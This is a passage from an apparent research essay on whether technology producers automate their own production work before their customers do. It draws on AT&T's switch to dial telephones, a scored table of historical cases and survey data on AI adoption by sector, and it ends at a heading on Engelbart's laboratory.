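For the first few decades, automatic equipment was not good enough for AT&T. The company's trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings and no better service than operators gave. AT&T kept testing the equipment almost continuously from 1907, but it did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about a decade later. At that point AT&T's engineers expected it to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

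Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the technology was only part of the difficulty. AT&T had built its whole business around operators, so replacing them meant changing many other things:

- The operator had recorded the length of each call, so exchanges needed a new way to bill customers. They also needed new arrangements for emergencies, enquiries and wrong numbers.
- Customers needed new telephones and new directories, and somebody had to teach them to dial. Some were annoyed at having to do the operator's work.
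- Exchanges had to rewire their equipment, and sometimes put up a new building for it. They hired technicians to maintain the machines and kept temporary operators until the day of the change.
- The new exchanges had to work with manual ones elsewhere, which required switchboards that could pass calls between the two.
- AT&T now spent less on wages and more on equipment, so it had to change its accounts. Any change in prices needed a regulator's approval.

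In large cities, telephone callers used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number, such as Main 1234. A dial had only ten positions and could not send a name, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits. M is on 6, A on 2 and I on 4, so a caller could dial the first three letters of Main as 624, then 1234. Without something like this, callers in every large city would have had to learn a new number for everyone they knew.

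Feigenbaum and Gross also built a simple model to show how links of this kind can block automation. It starts with a unit cost of 1 for each activity in a firm, and each activity involves both its own task and a shared task, such as switching. Automating either task saves α/2. Using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves a further β, because the two then fit together. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, this gives three possibilities:

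- all manual: 1 − β
- only switching automated: 1 − α/2
- everything automated: 1 − α − β

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the manual firm's cost is 0.85. If it automates only switching, its cost rises to 0.90, because the misfit costs more than the machine saves. If it automates everything, its cost falls to 0.65, but it has to pay for all the machines at once. Automating switching alone loses money whenever β is greater than α/2. The model shows how this could hold a company back, but it can't show that this happened at AT&T, because nobody measured AT&T's α or β.

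#### What the census shows

To look for wider changes inside the firm, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of cities switching to dial. Using these reports and AT&T's own list, they identified 688 American cities that had switched by April 1940. They used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare telephone workers in these cities, before and after the switch, with those in cities that had not yet switched. They concentrated on cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched on one day.

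Feigenbaum and Gross say the number of operators fell by nearly 50 per cent, but their statistical estimate, a drop of 0.443 in the natural logarithm, is a fall of about 36 per cent. Converted to percentages in the same way, their other estimates are a rise of about 14 per cent in the number of electrical engineers, a rise of 10 per cent in clerks and a fall of 10 per cent in electricians. The remaining operators were older on average, probably because they handled the calls that machines could not, such as long-distance ones.

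The results show that the rest of the workforce changed as switching was automated, but not how much the need for those changes had delayed automation. Even a machine that is easy to adopt needs people to maintain it, so new maintenance jobs don't show that adoption was difficult. The evidence that links between switching and other work held AT&T back before 1917 comes mainly from company documents, which also show that the early machines performed poorly. Both probably contributed to the delay, but it is hard to say how many of the 30 years each accounts for.

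#### Large cities first

The long delay after 1919 has a different explanation. Among *Q* subscribers there are

*Q*(*Q* − 1)/2

possible connections. A town with 500 telephones has about 125,000, while a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. The city has 90 times as many subscribers but about 8,000 times as many possible connections. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this made manual switching disproportionately expensive in large cities, so automation paid there first. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service. Among cities ranked 101st to 500th, the figure was 31 per cent, and among smaller ones only 7 per cent. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 people when it finally changed.

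The pattern is clear, but the formula probably exaggerates the cost. People call only a tiny fraction of those they could call, so work at the exchange need not grow as fast as the number of possible connections. Across the American industry, the number of telephone company employees per million calls even fell, from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial exchanges. This national average could hide serious problems in New York or Chicago, and AT&T's engineers certainly thought they had some. But it suggests that operators were still coping reasonably well in much of the country, which is another reason AT&T could wait to automate.

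#### Why some independents moved earlier

Thousands of independent telephone companies started up after AT&T's original patents ran out in 1894. A few of them installed Strowger's equipment years before AT&T did, particularly in small rural exchanges. These exchanges had too few calls to pay for an operator all night, so callers often had no service at night or at weekends. An automatic switch could give them service around the clock. AT&T wanted a cheaper and more reliable way to connect huge numbers of calls, so the early rural installations don't contradict the finding that automation paid best in large cities.

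Independents also had less to change. A small company could fit its directory, bills and few staff around the new switch without keeping thousands of other exchanges working with it. A new company might have no manual equipment to replace. Some early users were in cities, and in 1904 AT&T's engineers visited independents' automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton, Grand Rapids and other cities. Independents had bought the equipment from a separate manufacturer that grew out of Strowger's business, so AT&T's ownership of Western Electric gave it no lead over them.

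#### How well AT&T fits the test

AT&T's adoption lag depends heavily on the starting date. The company installed its first dial telephones 30 years after Strowger's invention, but only two years after its engineers judged the machines good enough for large cities, in 1917. The 30-year lag is too harsh a measure because it counts time when the equipment had failed AT&T's own trials, and the two-year lag is too lenient because other companies were already relying on such equipment. The fairest comparison is with independent telephone companies, which did the same work, and some of them were well over a decade ahead of AT&T.

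AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which could have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross think this unlikely to explain the delay, because regulators let it earn a return on its equipment and it could use new machines to justify higher prices. They also point to similar delays under different regulation in Britain, which opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia, where the same process ran from 1912 to 1991. But the state owned the telephone service in both countries, so the comparison provides little evidence of how strong competition would have affected the delay.

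AT&T is only a partial test of the argument about producers. It knew the technology, had the money and could order exactly the equipment it wanted from its own factory. But it did not control the whole workplace, because customers had to take over part of the operator's job, and it needed regulators to approve its prices. A computer maker checking a circuit with its own machine faces neither constraint. Western Electric, the part of AT&T that made the switches, is no test at all in this respect, because an automatic exchange connects telephone calls and can't help to build another exchange.

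The operators' jobs eventually largely disappeared. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that later groups of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because office and service work grew as telephone work shrank. But women who were already operators were more likely, ten years later, to have left paid work or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

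## How regular is the pattern once the misses are counted?

The pattern is irregular. Producers automated their own production work before their customers did in six of 21 cases from computing, manufacturing and telephony, and after them in seven. The other eight cases are unclear. Surveys of thousands of firms show that computing firms use AI more than most others, but the surveys reveal little about the few firms that make AI.

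### Why chosen cases mislead

Anyone looking for examples of the pattern will probably start with compilers and chip design. Both succeeded, and their inventors became famous and gave talks about them decades later. Fewer people remember that IBM's operating-system programmers were still writing assembly language years after IBM's customers had FORTRAN. A list of precedents made from memory will therefore contain too many cases that fit the pattern.

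Economists face a similar problem with factory data. Dunne (1991), in *Technology Usage in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, found that old plants often used new technologies about as much as young ones. One possible reason is that only the successful old plants had survived to be surveyed.

*The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth* (McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms, 1996) found that plants with more advanced technology were more productive, but concluded that this was mainly because good performers were more likely to use it. If the same is true of firms, the successful ones that people write about will often have been early users of many technologies, including their own, so their success can also mislead.

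Whether an industry automated first also depends on the starting date, which people usually choose after they know the outcome. AT&T's lag in adopting dial telephones, for example, is either 30 years or two, depending on the date chosen.

The definition of the industry leaves even more room for choice. If IBM is the producer of FORTRAN, then General Motors was a customer that adopted it about as early as IBM did, and the producer had no visible lead. But General Motors also helped write system software, so someone could reasonably count it as part of the software industry. Its quick adoption then becomes an example of an industry automating its own work. If the industry includes everyone who writes programs, FORTRAN has no outside customers, because using it means writing programs, and the claim that the industry automated its own work first cannot turn out false.

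### The cases side by side

In the table below, a case is early if the producer used the technology in its own production work before its customers used it in theirs, and late if the customers were first. For AT&T, the comparison is with independent telephone companies. A case is unclear if the dates are missing, neither side was ahead, or the producer had no separate customers.

The last column shows how much work the technology took over. "Slight" means little or none, "part" means most of the task named but with most of the job left to people, and "wide" means a large share of all the production work.

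| Task | First adopters | Producer's lag against customers | Left to people | Timing | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and wiring computer designs | Univac, by 1954 | Unknown | Writing the equations | Unclear | Part |
| Checking designs, printing diagrams | Aircraft makers (for their own calculations), then IBM | A few years behind | Logic design | Late | Part |
| Laying out chips, generating their logic | IBM, then Intel | No separate customers | Deciding what the chip does | Unclear | Part |
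| Designing chips on microprocessor machines | Buyers of microprocessors (for their own work), then Intel | Years behind | The same work as before | Late | Slight |
| Laying out chips with machine learning | Google, Nvidia | No separate customers | Most design, final approval | Unclear | Part |
| Joining subroutines (A-0, A-2) | Univac's programmers, then DuPont and others | Maker's routine use unknown | Choosing the subroutines | Unclear | Part |
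| Turning formulas into code (FORTRAN) | IBM and General Motors, 1957 | None visible | Choosing the method, finding mistakes | Unclear | Part |
| Writing operating systems in high-level languages | FORTRAN users (for other programs), later IBM | Over ten years behind | Design and testing | Late | Part |
| Compiling compilers with themselves | US Navy laboratory and MIT, about 1960 | Burroughs close behind, IBM years behind | Writing the compiler | Unclear | Part |
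| Diagramming software (CASE tools) | A few developers | Vendors' own use unknown | Most design and coding | Unclear | Slight |
| Developing Windows NT on itself | Microsoft, 1991 | Over two years ahead | Writing the code | Early | Slight |
| Drawing circuits on the Alto | Xerox PARC, 1970s | Up to eight years ahead | Choosing the circuits | Early | Part |
| Configuring orders (XCON) | Digital, 1980 | Ahead of nearly all companies | Assembly, updating the rules | Early | Part |
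| Running a website on rented servers | Customers of AWS, 2006 | Amazon four years behind | Running the data centres | Late | Part |
| Assigning programs to machines (Borg) | Google, early 2000s | About ten years ahead | Writing the programs | Early | Part |
| Using steam power | An ironworks and a coal mine, 1776 | Makers had no foundry until 1796 | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
| Milling grooves in drills | A gun maker, 1860s | Behind, gap unknown | Unknown | Late | Unclear |
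| Grinding machine parts | Brown & Sharpe, by the 1870s | Ahead, gap unknown | Running the machine | Early | Part |
| Cutting metal by numerical control | Aircraft firms, 1950s | Toolmakers ahead of the average customer | Most machining | Early | Slight |
| Making robots with robots | General Motors (for its own work), 1961 | About 20 years behind | Design, set-up, repair | Late | Wide |
| Connecting telephone calls | Independent companies | AT&T over ten years behind | Long-distance calls, upkeep | Late | Wide |

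The table excludes Apple's typewriters, Microsoft's LAN Manager and Digital managers' desktop computers because they mainly served general office work. It also excludes tool and die shops because they bought numerical control but didn't make it.

The extent was partial in 13 cases, slight in four, wide in two and unclear in two. Both wide cases, robots and telephone switching, were late.

This depends on scoring each step of chip design separately. Taken as a whole, over three decades, chip design is arguably a case of wide automation. If it also counts as early, it is the only precedent in the set that is both early and wide, and it is one of the cases people cite most.

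### What happens when doubtful cases change sides

All six early cases are open to challenge. Microsoft and Xerox were ahead of customers who couldn't yet buy the product. Digital did not sell expert systems when XCON began, and Google has never sold Borg. Brown & Sharpe needed a grinding machine for its sewing machines before it sold grinding machines. A strict scorer would call these five cases unclear, and might also count numerical control as a late case by comparing toolmakers with aircraft firms instead of the average metalworking firm.

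A more generous scorer could instead count more cases as early. Only computer and chip makers design computers and chips, so they could count as early if they started promptly. That would add four cases: the two early computer design systems, the layout and logic software, and the machine-learning tools. FORTRAN would be a fifth if programmers count as a single profession.

| Scoring | Early | Late | Unclear | Early, as a share of clear cases |
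|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 6 | 7 | 8 | 46% |
| Strict | 0 | 8 | 13 | 0% |
| Generous | 11 | 6 | 4 | 65% |

Both alternatives are defensible, so the share of cases that fit the pattern could be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds. Even the generous scoring leaves six late cases, which rules out a general law that producers go first.

These percentages describe only the 21 cases here, so they don't estimate how often producers go first. The cases are few and hand-picked. We know about them because somebody thought them worth writing about, and nobody has a list of the other technologies that could have been included. The cases also aren't independent, since 15 of them come from computing and IBM appears in five.

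### AI use by sector

Statistical offices choose firms to survey without knowing what they will answer, so their figures don't depend on anyone's choice of examples. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms whether they use at least one of a list of AI technologies. Its latest EU-wide figures, for 2025, cover firms with ten or more staff. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 20 per cent of firms used AI, but the share was over 60 per cent in information and communication. Professional and scientific firms came next at 40 per cent, while construction, transport and hospitality were generally below 12 per cent.

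Two national surveys are more recent. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) puts AI use at 96 per cent in publishing, content production and computing services, compared with 55 per cent overall. In Turkey, 14 per cent of all firms used AI in 2026, compared with 63.7 per cent of those in telecommunications, programming and IT, according to a newspaper report, Milliyet's *Türkiye yapay zekayı en çok bilişimde, en az inşaatta kullanıyor* (2026).

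The US Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business is surveyed every twelve weeks. According to slides from the National Academies, about 117,000 businesses replied while the survey included a special set of AI questions, a response rate of around 10 per cent. With so few replies, the figures could be inaccurate if AI users are more or less willing than others to respond.

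Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", which is close to production work. It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", which includes office work. About 9 per cent of firms were using AI in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses Census data to report a figure of 17.3 per cent in the first survey with the new wording. Some of the increase was probably real, but a near doubling in under five months suggests that the broader question accounts for much of it.

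In October 2026, after an executive order, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". The change made little visible difference to the national figure, which went from 24.6 per cent to 24.2 and then 25.0.

The Census Bureau has published sector figures under both of the earlier wordings. The 2023 figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) and those for 2026 from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The table sets them beside the European ones:

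| Survey | Information or computing sector | All firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, autumn 2023, production only | 13.8% | 3.8% | 3.6 |
| United States, May 2026, any function | 39.7% | 19.8% | 2.0 |
| European Union, 2025 | over 60% | 20.0% | over 3 |
| Turkey, 2026 | 63.7% | 14% | 4.6 |
| Finland, 2026 | 96% | 55% | 1.7 |

The sector was well ahead in every survey. Finland's ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 (100/55), because 55 per cent of all firms there use AI, so its low ratio doesn't mean a weak lead. The two American ratios are hard to compare because both the question and the overall level of use changed between them.

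Other data show the same order of sectors but higher levels of use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index based on what firms spend through Ramp, a corporate card company. More than half of the firms in the index were paying for AI by September 2026, about twice the Census share, and the information sector has led since 2023. The index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI.

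#### Producers of AI, or firms with digital work?

Very few firms in these sectors make AI. The American information sector also includes newspapers, film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. Suppose, for illustration, that AI producers make up 1 per cent of its firms. If all of them use AI, then so do (39.7 − 1)/99, or 39.1 per cent, of the remaining firms. If none of them do, the figure is 39.7/99, or 40.1 per cent. The sector would have a large lead either way, so we can't tell from the lead whether AI companies adopted AI early.

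The figures for finance suggest that digital work explains much of the lead. Banks and insurers mostly buy their AI, yet 33.9 per cent of American finance firms were using it in May 2026, only 5.8 points fewer than in information. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts the standard errors of the sector figures at about 1 to 3 points. If each figure has a standard error of 2, the difference between them has one of

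√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points,

so the gap is only about twice its own standard error. Among very large firms, the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports use rates of 50 to 60 per cent in information, professional services and finance alike.

The same paper shows that AI use in "any business function" is a poor measure of AI use in production work, since a software company counts as a user even if it uses AI only to write advertisements. Among firms that used AI, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in IT.

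Computing firms may still have a lead of their own in using AI. In Turkey, 63.7 per cent of them used it, compared with 30.2 per cent of finance firms. The lead for information and communication firms is larger in Europe than in America, perhaps partly because European statistics include programming firms in that group, while American statistics put custom programming under professional services. These figures support the idea that people who write software take up AI early, but they don't show that AI companies are ahead of other software teams.

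### Factory technology in 1988 and 1993

Two older surveys asked about particular technologies, which makes it easier to connect each technology with its makers. In 1988 the Census Bureau sent its Survey of Manufacturing Technology to 10,526 American plants with at least 20 employees, and 9,682 replied. It surveyed another 8,336 in 1993. The plants came from five industry groups: metal products, machinery and computers, electronics, transport equipment, and instruments. Each plant reported which of 17 technologies it used. McGuckin and colleagues give the results, weighted to represent all plants of this size in these industries.

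The machinery and computer group includes the makers of machine tools, robots and computers. If makers tend to be early users, it should lead in all three:

| Technology | Machinery and computers, 1988 and 1993 | All five groups, 1988 and 1993 | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerically controlled machines | 56.7%, 61.9% | 41.4%, 46.9% | Machinery and computers |
| Simple pick-and-place robots | 5.8%, 5.4% | 7.7%, 8.6% | Electronics |
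| Other robots | 5.2%, 3.6% | 5.7%, 4.8% | Transport equipment |
| Computers on the factory floor | 28.1%, 28.1% | 27.3%, 26.9% | Electronics |

The group led clearly in numerical control. Because it makes up a third of all the plants, it also raises the overall average. Without it, the 1988 average falls to about 34 per cent, compared with the group's 57 per cent. But the group was only about average in factory computers and below average in both kinds of robot. Transport equipment was far ahead in the more versatile robots, at 10.5 per cent in 1988 and 11.7 per cent in 1993.

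These results have the same weakness as the AI surveys. The machinery group had more than 13,000 plants, and many of them made pumps, engines or farm equipment. These plants cut a lot of metal, so they had good reason to buy numerically controlled machines even if they had never made one. Robot makers were too few to affect the average, so the group's low score doesn't show that robot makers were late to use robots themselves.

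The surveys also don't measure how much a plant relied on a technology. Dunne points out that they count a plant as a user whether it is trying out a machine or using it fully. Some of the trials evidently failed. McGuckin and colleagues found that, among 1,708 plants with complete data for both years, the average plant added or dropped about four technologies between the surveys, for a net gain of only half a technology.

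### What data would settle it

Some of the necessary data on factory technology may already exist, because the 1993 survey also asked when each plant had first used a technology. With access to the individual replies, researchers could compare plants that make numerically controlled machines with plants of the same size that do similar cutting but make something else, and see which started using those machines earlier. Plants that had closed by 1993 would still be missing. Researchers would also need to choose the technologies before finding out who used them first, so that they had a sample rather than a set of hand-picked stories.

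Published data on AI use group companies too broadly to separate AI companies from other software companies. DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* lists 50 activity groups in Eurostat's data, and the US Census Bureau also publishes figures for subsectors. These can separate some computing firms from broadcasters. The Census Bureau's latest AI questions cover 15 business functions, including research and development, and breaking down the answers for that function by subsector would come closer to measuring AI use in production work.

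The most direct test would compare AI companies with similar software teams elsewhere by measuring how much of the same task each team still did by hand a year after both got the same model.

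## Why do some producers automate their own work early and others late?

Producers automated their own work first in only about half of the clear cases, so making a technology does not by itself explain using it early. Researchers have proposed other causes, and the case histories suggest more. Each fits only some cases, but the two that explain them best are whether the tool does the job well enough and how much other work has to change around it.

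### Who needs the tool, and who knows the work

*Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) defines lead users as those who face a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a lot from a solution. A producer that is also a lead user of its own kind of product has a good reason to automate its own work early. But customers can be lead users too, as aircraft firms were when they needed curved metal parts.

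Electronics firms in the 1980s fit the idea well. *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (Urban and von Hippel, 1986) surveyed 136 users of software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold chips and connect them. A statistical program sorted the replies into three groups. Everyone in one group of 33 worked at a firm that had built its own design software, and nobody in the other two groups did. The builders had started using such software in 1973 on average, compared with 1979 and 1980 for the other two groups. Their boards were also more complicated, averaging 6.8 layers of wiring against 4.4 and 4.2. One firm had spent more than 25 person-years on its system because it could not buy anything good enough.

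The survey can't show that complicated boards led these firms to start early. It measured the boards in 1985, twelve years after the typical builder had begun, and good software may have made denser boards possible. The program also used the starting dates to form the groups, which probably exaggerates the gap between them.

A firm with a strong need to automate may still do so late, because the tool also has to work. AT&T had more calls to connect than any other telephone company and knew by the 1900s that its big-city switchboards were in trouble, yet small independent companies automated before it did.

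Von Hippel's other idea is that information can be "sticky", meaning that it costs a lot to move to the person who needs it in a form they can use (von Hippel 1994, *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*). This is often because an expert can't put a skill into words, or because nobody knows which details matter. For example, one scientist imagined trying to copy a colleague's detector without knowing that the technician always weighed down the glued parts with a copy of a physics journal.

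Passing on know-how can be expensive. In 26 international projects that von Hippel cites, it took 19 per cent of the total budget on average, and 59 per cent in one project. In another study, engineers diagnosing 27 faults in machines that assembled circuit boards switched between their laboratory and the customer's factory about twice per fault, and sometimes as many as seven times.

A producer that automates its own work can avoid much of the difficulty of explaining that work to outsiders. At Univac, the people who knew the rules for wiring a computer worked alongside people who could program one, so together they could turn the rules into a checking program.

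In custom chip design, by contrast, the producer's knowledge of its own work helped to automate the work and also moved much of it to customers. Designing a chip required the manufacturer's knowledge of what its factory could make and the customer's knowledge of what the chip had to do. At first the manufacturer's engineers designed each chip, sent the customer an expensive prototype and started again when it turned out wrong. Manufacturers later built their factories' limits into design software and gave it to customers, who could then design a chip and test it by simulation. It made sense to write down the factory's rules once because they apply to every chip, while each customer's needs apply to only one. A hypothetical manufacturer with 200 customers would otherwise have to explain its factory 200 times.

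### What else has to change

A new tool is often useless until people rearrange their work around it, a process economists call co-invention. The economist Timothy Bresnahan gave Stanford News the example of electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine in the middle. Small electric motors could go anywhere, but most of the benefit came when owners redesigned the building so that work flowed in a logical order.

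Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tested how much these costs matter. They followed 12,545 American computing centres that had mainframes (large central computers) in 1989. Over the next five years, many of them tried client/server systems, in which desktop computers handle interaction with the user and smaller shared machines, called servers, hold the data. The trade press expected organisations with the most complicated mainframe systems to switch first because they were the least satisfied with them.

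Computer centres that mainly ran scientific calculations were the first to move from mainframes to servers, because a calculation involves few people besides the scientist who wants the answer. The slowest were centres that had written their own complex software for many users at once, such as the systems behind cash machines and airline reservations. The expected wait before buying a first server differed by more than 25 per cent between the two kinds of centre. By 1994 about 60 per cent of all the centres had added some server-type hardware, but only 15 per cent had got rid of their last mainframe.

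The results by industry also count against the idea that producers go first. Computer makers were among the early switchers, but so were oil, chemical and instrument companies, which employed many engineers and had fairly simple systems to change. Business services, which included the system integrators who build computer systems for other people, were among the late switchers. The study covers all central computing, including accounts and payroll, so it is only indirect evidence about production work. A major strength is that Bresnahan and Greenstein used each centre's software in 1989 to predict what the centre did afterwards, rather than choosing an explanation to suit each case.

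High co-invention costs don't always delay automation. Digital's order-checking program, XCON, needed constant upkeep, yet Digital was one of the first companies to rely on an expert system. Most of the upkeep came later, and the company could try the prototype without reorganising a factory.

Feigenbaum and Gross explain that automating a task requires little co-invention when the task has little effect on other work. Farmers could plant hybrid corn without changing much else on the farm, and washing machines replaced hand washing without affecting the rest of the household's work. Supermarket barcode scanners required far more co-invention. Suppliers had to print codes on their packaging, and shops had to install stock-control software and train their staff. Telephone switching was an extreme case because it affected nearly everything else AT&T did.

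Microsoft moved its Windows NT programmers onto NT even though their tasks were linked and one person's mistake could hold up 200 others. Dave Cutler could order the change because he was in charge of everyone affected. AT&T, by contrast, had to persuade customers to dial their own calls and convince doubtful managers at its regional companies that automatic switches were reliable and would save money.

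### Work that suits a machine

Automation is easier when the work is already in a form a machine can read. Programmers had to put their code on cards or tape anyway, so a compiler needed no extra clerk to prepare its input. IBM, by contrast, needed clerks to code its engineers' sketches. But Amazon took years longer than its first customers to move to its own cloud service, even though its online shop was software from the start.

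Producers can also automate earlier when they can quickly spot a tool's mistakes, because they can then use it even if it is unreliable. Engineers at Intel, for example, could use early design-checking software because they could dismiss its false alarms. Checking a company's new central computer system costs much more. Bresnahan and Greenstein describe how firms often ran the old and new systems side by side until they trusted the new one, which could take many months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in duplicate computing.

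Tool and die shops could also check their work easily, since a machinist can measure a finished part with a gauge in minutes. The shops were still slow to buy numerically controlled machines, mainly because they could not afford them.

Complex products put pressure on firms to automate, as Intel found when its chips started becoming too complex for its old design methods. IBM's operating system OS/360 was also a huge project, yet its programmers wrote it in assembly language. A good compiler was more valuable on a project that size, but compiled programs were still slower than those written in assembly.

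### Reasons to wait

People who are skilled at one method may not notice a better one. Von Hippel describes a 1942 experiment in which people solved puzzles by measuring out water with jars. One group began with five puzzles that all required the same three-jar method. On later puzzles that two jars could solve, 81 per cent of this group still used the longer method. Nobody did in the group that had skipped the first five puzzles. Intel's layout staff did something similar when they received a new editor but kept drawing shapes one at a time.

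Many programmers adopted FORTRAN within a year or so, and Bresnahan and Greenstein found little sign that computing departments blocked change to protect themselves. Among centres with complex systems, those where the share of software written in-house was 25 percentage points higher waited 10 to 15 per cent longer to get their first server. But in-house software did not delay the removal of the last mainframe, which staff should have resisted most if they wanted to protect their position. It seems more likely that the first delay occurred because staff needed time to learn how to rewrite their programs.

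Poor output is a better explanation for delay. Compiled code was too slow for IBM's system programmers, and the early automatic switches were no better than AT&T's operators. Yet IBM's engineers used computer-drawn diagrams for years before these looked as good as a draftsman's, because an ugly diagram could still show the right connections. The output only has to be good enough for its purpose, which may be well below the best an expert can do.

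Small production runs held back automation at machine-tool makers, which could not spread the cost of special equipment over many identical parts. Digital could automate even though most of its orders were one of a kind, because its XCON software could configure each new order with the same rules, while a factory might need new fixtures for each new part.

There is less evidence that engineers are too busy with customers' orders to improve their own workshops. This explanation is plausible for the CASE tools of the 1980s, which slowed a team's first project while people learned to use them. But free time was not enough for machine-tool makers to automate. During slumps, they kept skilled workers on with less to do but had little money to spend on new machines.

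### Does fit predict early use better?

Most of the delays happened because the tool did the producer's work badly or because adopting it meant changing too much else. Several other causes affect timing through these two. For example, machine-readable work needs less rearranging, and easy checking makes a mediocre tool good enough. This suggests that producers automate their own work early when a tool does the task well enough for its purpose and people can use it without changing much of the work around it.

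The table shows how well this hypothesis fits the 13 cases in which either the producer or its customers were clearly first. Fit is assessed as of when the first users adopted the tool.

| Producer's task | Timing | Fit | Does fit give the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Windows NT on itself | Early | Poor: it crashed often | No |
| Drawing circuits on the Alto | Early | Good | Yes |
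| Configuring orders (XCON) | Early | Good | Yes |
| Assigning programs to machines (Borg) | Early | Good | Yes |
| Grinding machine parts | Early | Good | Yes |
| Cutting metal by numerical control | Early | Poor: costly for small batches | No |
| Checking IBM's computer designs | Late | Good | No |
| Designing chips on microprocessor machines | Late | Poor: too weak | Yes |
| Writing operating systems in high-level languages | Late | Poor: code too slow | Yes |
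| Running Amazon's shop on AWS | Late | Poor: old systems in the way | Yes |
| Making robots with robots | Late | Poor: few, complicated products | Yes |
| Connecting AT&T's calls | Late | Poor until about 1917 | Yes |
| Milling grooves in drills | Late | Unknown | Can't tell |

Fit correctly predicts nine of the 12 cases that can be judged, compared with six for the rule that producers always go first.

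This comparison makes the fit hypothesis look stronger than it is. Once we know that a firm was slow to use a tool, we can easily find a reason why the tool fitted badly. XCON, Borg and the grinding machine also started as solutions to the producer's own problem, so they were almost bound to fit. Without them, the hypothesis is right in six cases out of nine, which is no better than guessing "late" every time. The computing centres are better evidence, because Bresnahan and Greenstein measured the complexity of each centre's software before it switched. Their results support the part of the hypothesis about changing other work, but provide little evidence about how well a tool must perform.

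Windows NT is the hardest case to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its programmers switched from a more stable system to NT because they were building it and needed to find its faults. How well a tool fits a firm's work may therefore predict when the firm will adopt it to save work, but a firm that wants to test its own product has a reason to use it early even if it fits badly.

### How much does freedom from regulation matter?

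Freedom from regulation can't explain why some producers automated their own work before others. Outside approval was a significant issue for only one of the 13 producers, AT&T. Of the other 12, six were early and six were late. No regulator or professional body had to approve early cases such as Univac's checking program and Digital's use of XCON, or late ones such as IBM's use of a high-level language to write an operating system and Amazon's use of its own servers.

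Even at AT&T, regulation could both discourage and encourage automation. The company needed official approval to change its prices, and newspaper reports of operators losing their jobs eventually led to hearings in Congress. But those hearings came around 1940, when 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones were already on dial, so they can't have caused the early delay. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that a limit on profit margins gave AT&T a reason to handle more calls, which required clearing the bottleneck at the switchboard. Regulators also faced criticism for allowing price rises instead of pressing the company to become more efficient.

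Among the computing centres, electric utilities were early to switch from mainframes and gas utilities were late, although American states regulated the prices of both. This is weak evidence about rules that directly restrict a tool, because the gas group was small and nobody needed a regulator's permission to replace a mainframe.

Such rules could still cause long delays. A fair test would need producers who must get approval before they change how they work, such as aircraft makers, who must show a regulator that a new design is safe. With only AT&T as an example, we can't tell how much time the other producers saved by not needing permission.

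## Did using their own tools make producers improve those tools faster?

Using their own products probably helped chip makers keep improving their chips at a steady rate, but there is no good evidence that it sped up the improvement. Each doubling in chip density took more research effort than the one before, even though the researchers had better computers each time. A Californian laboratory made the most deliberate attempt to improve tools by using them in the 1960s. The laboratory produced the computer mouse, but later lost most of its funding.

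### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization. His report for the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), proposed using computers to make people better at solving complicated problems. He thought a person's ability depended on a system of tools, language, working methods and training, as well as natural talent. To show how much the tool matters, he tied a brick to a pencil and tested how well people could write with it. In one imagined example, an architect designs a house on a screen while the computer works out whether sunlight off the windows will dazzle passing drivers.

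Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers instead of architects. A programmer could solve realistic problems alone and without much reference material, which made experiments easier. Programs were already in a form that a computer could process, and the results were easy to judge because a program either works or doesn't. Programmers also had access to computers, which few other people had in 1962.

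Another of Engelbart's reasons became the basis of the whole plan. Building the new tools would take a great deal of programming, so anything that helped programmers would also help the project. He called this the "regenerative" feature.

Engelbart wanted to begin with four to six people, whose job would be to make themselves better at their job. They would first build simple ways to write and rearrange text on a screen, then use these to build more powerful tools, and so on up to programming. He preferred quick, rough improvements to careful ones because the team could start using them sooner. If nobody could see an obvious gain after a year or so, it would be time for more careful science. Once the method worked, a second team would turn the tools into products for other people, beginning with programmers elsewhere.

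### What the laboratory built

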